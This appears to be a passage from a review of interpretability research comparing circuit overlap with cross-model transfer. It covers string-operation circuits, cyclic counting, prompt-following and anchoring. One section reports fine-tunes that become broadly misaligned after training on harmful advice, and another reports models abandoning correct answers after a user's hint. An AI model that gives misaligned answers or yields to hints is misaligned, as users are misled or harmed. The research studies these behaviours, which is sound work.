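High overlap can accompany poor transfer even when the rankings are very stable. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing, swapping the first and last symbols, or moving the first symbol to the end. For each operation, they used optimisation to find a small set of neurons that reproduced the model's output when all other neurons were set to their average values.

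Most pairs of circuits had a J between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with J between 0.36 and 0.42, but they did poorly on each other's tasks:

| Circuit | Accuracy on reversing | Accuracy on swapping | Accuracy on shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swapping | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Shifting | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Some of the swapping circuit's 27% accuracy at reversing strings may come from short strings, since reversing three symbols gives the same result as swapping the first and last. By contrast, the circuit for repeating a string twice was 90% accurate at copying, and the circuit for repeating only the last symbol was 83% accurate. Both operations include copying, and the copying circuit, the smallest, lay largely inside the others.

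Noise is unlikely to explain these results, because five searches for one operation, each with a different random seed, returned exactly the same circuit. The neurons common to reversing, swapping and shifting may handle something all three operations need, while the other neurons determine where each symbol goes.

To test transfer, Mondorf and colleagues ran a circuit on another task while holding the neurons outside it at their average values from the circuit's original task. Some failures may therefore come from these fixed values rather than from the circuit.

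The scores also depended on which parts of the output the researchers measured. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on swapping when they averaged over the whole output, but 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers. A base model and its tuned version also agree on most of their output, so a transfer test between them should focus on the tokens that the behaviour changes.

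Combining two circuits could produce an ability that neither had alone. At repeating only the last symbol of a string, the circuit for repeating the whole string was 6% accurate and the circuit for reversing it was 0% accurate, but the two together were 78% accurate. A large set of components can therefore pass a transfer test that the smaller circuits within it fail.

### Successful transfer between circuits with little overlap

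Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found the opposite combination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied tasks that require counting forwards or backwards around a cycle, such as finding the day two days after Wednesday or the month before March. For each of seven cycles, they found a small set of MLP neurons in one layer that preserved most of the model's preference for the right answer. The median J between these sets was only 0.12.

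One study tested transfer from weekdays to months by running a month prompt with the weekday circuit's neurons set to zero, then giving those neurons the values they had on a weekday prompt. This restored much more of the lost performance when the weekday prompt asked for the same shift as the month prompt, such as two steps forward, than when it asked for a different shift. The difference averaged 65% of the lost performance across 42 ordered pairs of tasks.

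This is good evidence that the inserted activations carry information about the shift, but weaker evidence that they carry the rest of the computation. Desai and Pendharkar also compared the matching donor with one from the opposite side of the cycle and with a random set of neurons. The matching donor's average advantage over all three controls was 0.25. If these averages cover the same cases, its advantage over these two controls averaged only about 0.05, because (0.65 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 is 0.25.

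The low overlap may also exaggerate how separate the circuits are. The researchers scored only prompts on which zeroing the weekday neurons affected the month answer, so those neurons mattered for the month answers even though most were missing from the month circuit. One explanation is that the circuits' neuron lists were incomplete. All seven circuits passed the researchers' sufficiency test on the prompts used for selection, but only three passed on new ones. Neither neuron overlap nor a more detailed measure of similarity between the circuits' operations predicted well which pairs would transfer best.

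### Three models with emergent misalignment

Haseeb and Tahir made the most direct comparison of sibling models. They made three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on reckless financial advice and one on dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. All three gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of unrelated questions.

For each fine-tune, the researchers computed a direction in layer 23 that separates misaligned from aligned answers. They then patched one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and scored the head by how far this moved the base model's activations towards that direction. They ranked 368 heads by this score, 16 in each of the 23 earlier layers.

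Three heads were in the top five of every model. Any two models shared exactly three of their top five heads (J = 0.43) and seven of their top ten (J = 0.54). Both values would fall in the unclassified middle band of Pandere and colleagues' rule, but they are far above chance. The calculation below estimates chance overlap first for heads drawn from all 368, then for heads drawn only from the 96 in layers 17 to 22, where all the selected heads lie.

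| | All 368 heads | 96 heads in layers 17 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of heads in both of two top fives | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Probability that two top fives share at least three heads | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |
| Probability that the same three or more heads are in all three top fives | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

A stricter calculation holds fixed the number of heads selected in each layer of each model. For example, two of the medical model's top five heads are in layer 21, as are three of the sports model's. The expected number in common by chance is then 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the pair, and the probability of sharing three is between 0.05% and 0.3%. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation even after matching by layer.

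These calculations can't rule out that the overlap comes from the common parent. A harmless fine-tune would be a better reference. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth copy on harmless medical advice but did not report a ranking of its heads.

To test whether the selected heads affect behaviour, the researchers had each model answer nine new prompts, 16 times each, with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by the base model's. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

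| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Base model's outputs for the selected heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Base model's outputs for random heads, on average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Every selected set reduced misalignment more than any of its ten random sets did, without making the answers less coherent. The effect is least certain in the medical model, where the difference from the random average was 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). These replacements show that each model's own top heads matter, but not that the heads do the same thing in all three models.

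Haseeb and Tahir's cross-model test addresses this more directly. They gave two models the same prompt and answer, then replaced the outputs of the three shared heads in one model with those from the other. They measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. The recovery ratio was 0 if the inserted outputs had the same effect as the base model's, and 1 if they had the same effect as the receiving model's own.

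The average recovery ratio ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. The upper value comes partly from averaging ratios over prompts. Dividing the average changes instead gives a range of about 0.58 to 1.09. The table shows those changes, as the increase in preference for the misaligned answer compared with using the base model's heads:

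| Donor of the three heads | Medical receiver | Financial receiver | Sports receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Financial | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Sports | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

In the medical model, the three donors had almost the same effect. The financial and sports heads were also nearly interchangeable in the other two models, while the medical heads had a smaller effect. On one prompt, the three heads made the misaligned answer less likely in every model, and all the donors reproduced this unusual effect. This suggests that the heads respond similarly to prompts in all three models, which the overlap score could not have shown.

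These results cover only part of the mechanism. The three shared heads contributed 0.06 to 0.12 to the preference for misaligned answers on the test prompts. On ten other prompts, fine-tuning raised that preference by about 0.29 in each model. If the two sets of prompts are comparable, the shared heads account for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the change. Installing all five selected heads in the base model moved its activations only 22 to 52% of the way towards the fine-tuned model's along the misalignment direction. The heads may also mostly pass on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers.

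The transfer test lacked an important control. Haseeb and Tahir used the harmless medical fine-tune as a receiver, and replacing five of its heads with the base model's barely changed its preferences. But they did not use it as a donor, so the recovery ratios may reflect something common to fine-tuned models. They also didn't transfer random heads between models, although they checked that reinserting a model's own outputs changed nothing.

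The test data were also narrow, with only nine prompts, and the ratios for individual prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The medical model wrote all the aligned and misaligned answers, which may have favoured its style. The receivers only judged these fixed answers, so the experiment did not test whether transferred heads make a model write misaligned answers of its own. All the models had the same parent and architecture, so the result may not extend to models trained separately.

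The study as a whole gives stronger evidence that three heads play a shared role than its overlap scores alone do. It does not establish that the models share the whole mechanism of emergent misalignment, or that the shared part is specific to misalignment.

### Other fine-tunes of one parent

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) provides the reference overlap that Haseeb and Tahir's study lacks. Gupta and Gupta examined whether a model follows the prompt when the prompt contradicts a remembered fact, much as Pandere and colleagues did. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways, then found the top eight heads in several of the resulting models by disabling each head in turn.

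Each of these models shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, for a J of 0.78 or 1. A matched fact-recall task shared none of the eight, so the high overlap was not just due to heads that matter for every task. Disabling the conflict heads also hurt the conflict task far more than the recall task.

But the overlap did not reflect how much the behaviour had changed. One model, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, hardly improved at following the prompt and shared all eight heads. Another, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, improved from 59% to 96% on questions like those in its training data and shared seven.

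Gupta and Gupta also computed a direction from the starting model alone: its average activation when it followed the prompt minus its average activation when it answered from memory. Adding this direction to the starting model recovered 35% of the improvement that preference training had produced. Subtracting it from the preference-trained model lowered the rate of following the prompt to 43%, compared with 70% for a random direction of the same size. The direction therefore still worked after training, as Pandere and colleagues predicted for control tools in base and instruction-tuned models but did not test. This supports their prediction only indirectly, because Gupta and Gupta's starting model was already instruction-tuned.

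The subtraction may also have removed more than training added. In another model, trained on examples of conflict, it lowered the rate of following the prompt from 67% to 27%, below the starting model's rate of 46% with a random direction. The doses differed, so the comparison is rough, but the direction seems to control following the prompt in general, not only the improvement from training.

The result also depended on the layer where the researchers intervened. In a Llama model, subtracting the direction at layer 15 lowered the rate by 20 percentage points compared with a random direction. Subtracting it at layer 21 lowered the rate by only 2 points, so researchers who tested only that layer would have recorded a failed transfer.

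A shared set of top heads can also distract from what has changed. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They found eight important heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples. In the resulting models, resetting the same eight heads to their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%.

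In Tulu-3-8B, another Llama fine-tune, copying the base model's query and output weights into the important heads barely changed how often the model gave in to hints (80% before, 81 to 82% after). The difference between the base and tuned models therefore didn't lie in those weights. The behaviour may have stayed the same because the heads still received the tuned model's inputs.

Gupta and colleagues then compared two successive checkpoints from Tulu-3-8B's training and two from OLMo-2-7B's. In each pair, the later checkpoint, produced by reinforcement learning, was more sensitive to hints. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints moved each checkpoint's sensitivity 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. All the heads that mostly attend to the hinted answer are in later layers than these six.

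In the final controls, none of the 20 random six-layer sets tested in each model family moved more than 30% of the difference. Some earlier random sets in Tulu had moved 63 to 74%, but those sets included a layer with an important head. The study does not report J between checkpoints, but its transfers suggest that two models can use the same top heads while the change in behaviour comes largely from other layers.

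*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studies how an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's numerical estimate towards it, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Within each model, circuits for low and high numbers had similar top edges and transferred well to each other's prompts. Instruction tuning left the important edges in broadly the same layers but changed which of them mattered most. Small circuits transferred less reliably between the base and tuned versions, so agreement about layers did not ensure that a circuit from one version would work in the other.

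### Interpreting the four combinations

No universal value of J separates high overlap from low, so "high" here means clearly above the overlap for unrelated tasks, and "low" means close to it or below it. Haseeb and Tahir's models are hard to classify because nobody has measured the overlap between one model's list for misalignment and another's list for an unrelated behaviour. Their J of 0.43 to 0.54 is far above chance. It is below the average J of 0.56 for unrelated tasks in Li and Subramani's study, but the circuits in that study included MLP blocks.

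Studies that report a failed transfer should check that the transfer could have succeeded. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports that inserting one model's activations into another did not reliably improve the receiving model's performance on questions that require several steps. The receiving model's answers contained the right answer 8.8% of the time without help, 9.3% with the best method of adding activations, and 0.3% when its activations were replaced outright. The study attributes the failure to differences in the size and direction of the activations. But passing the information as ordinary text didn't help either (8.3%), so the receiving model might have been unable to use even a well-translated signal.

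*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines attention heads by patching their activations between prompts that call for different computations. It does not count a small change in the answers' probabilities as transfer if their order stays the same. It also includes donor prompts that have the same answer but need a different computation, because a patch might supply a familiar answer without transferring the method. Both precautions would be useful when patching between models.

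The table gives the most likely interpretations of each combination, assuming the transfer test had suitable controls. Most examples come from within one model.

| Overlap | Transfer | Likeliest readings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Succeeds | The models share at least part of the mechanism. If a donor without the behaviour works equally well, common ancestry is a better explanation. | Gupta and Gupta: fine-tuned models share seven or eight of eight heads with their parent, and a direction from the parent still controls the behaviour. |
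| High | Fails | The shared components do different jobs, or the unshared ones carry out the decisive step. Between models, the signals may also be incompatible. | Mondorf and colleagues: circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting, within one model. |
| Low | Succeeds | The search returned different parts of one mechanism, the lists were incomplete, or the circuits differed in size. The transferred part may also have been large enough to supply the answer by itself. | Prakash and colleagues: J was at most 0.41 between two models, but the base model's circuit worked in the tuned one. Within one model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits that did the same work. |
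| Low | Fails | The mechanisms probably differ if each list is repeatable and transfer works within each model. Otherwise, noise or incompatible signals could explain both results. | Hanna and colleagues: most pairs of unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small. There is no clear example between two models. |
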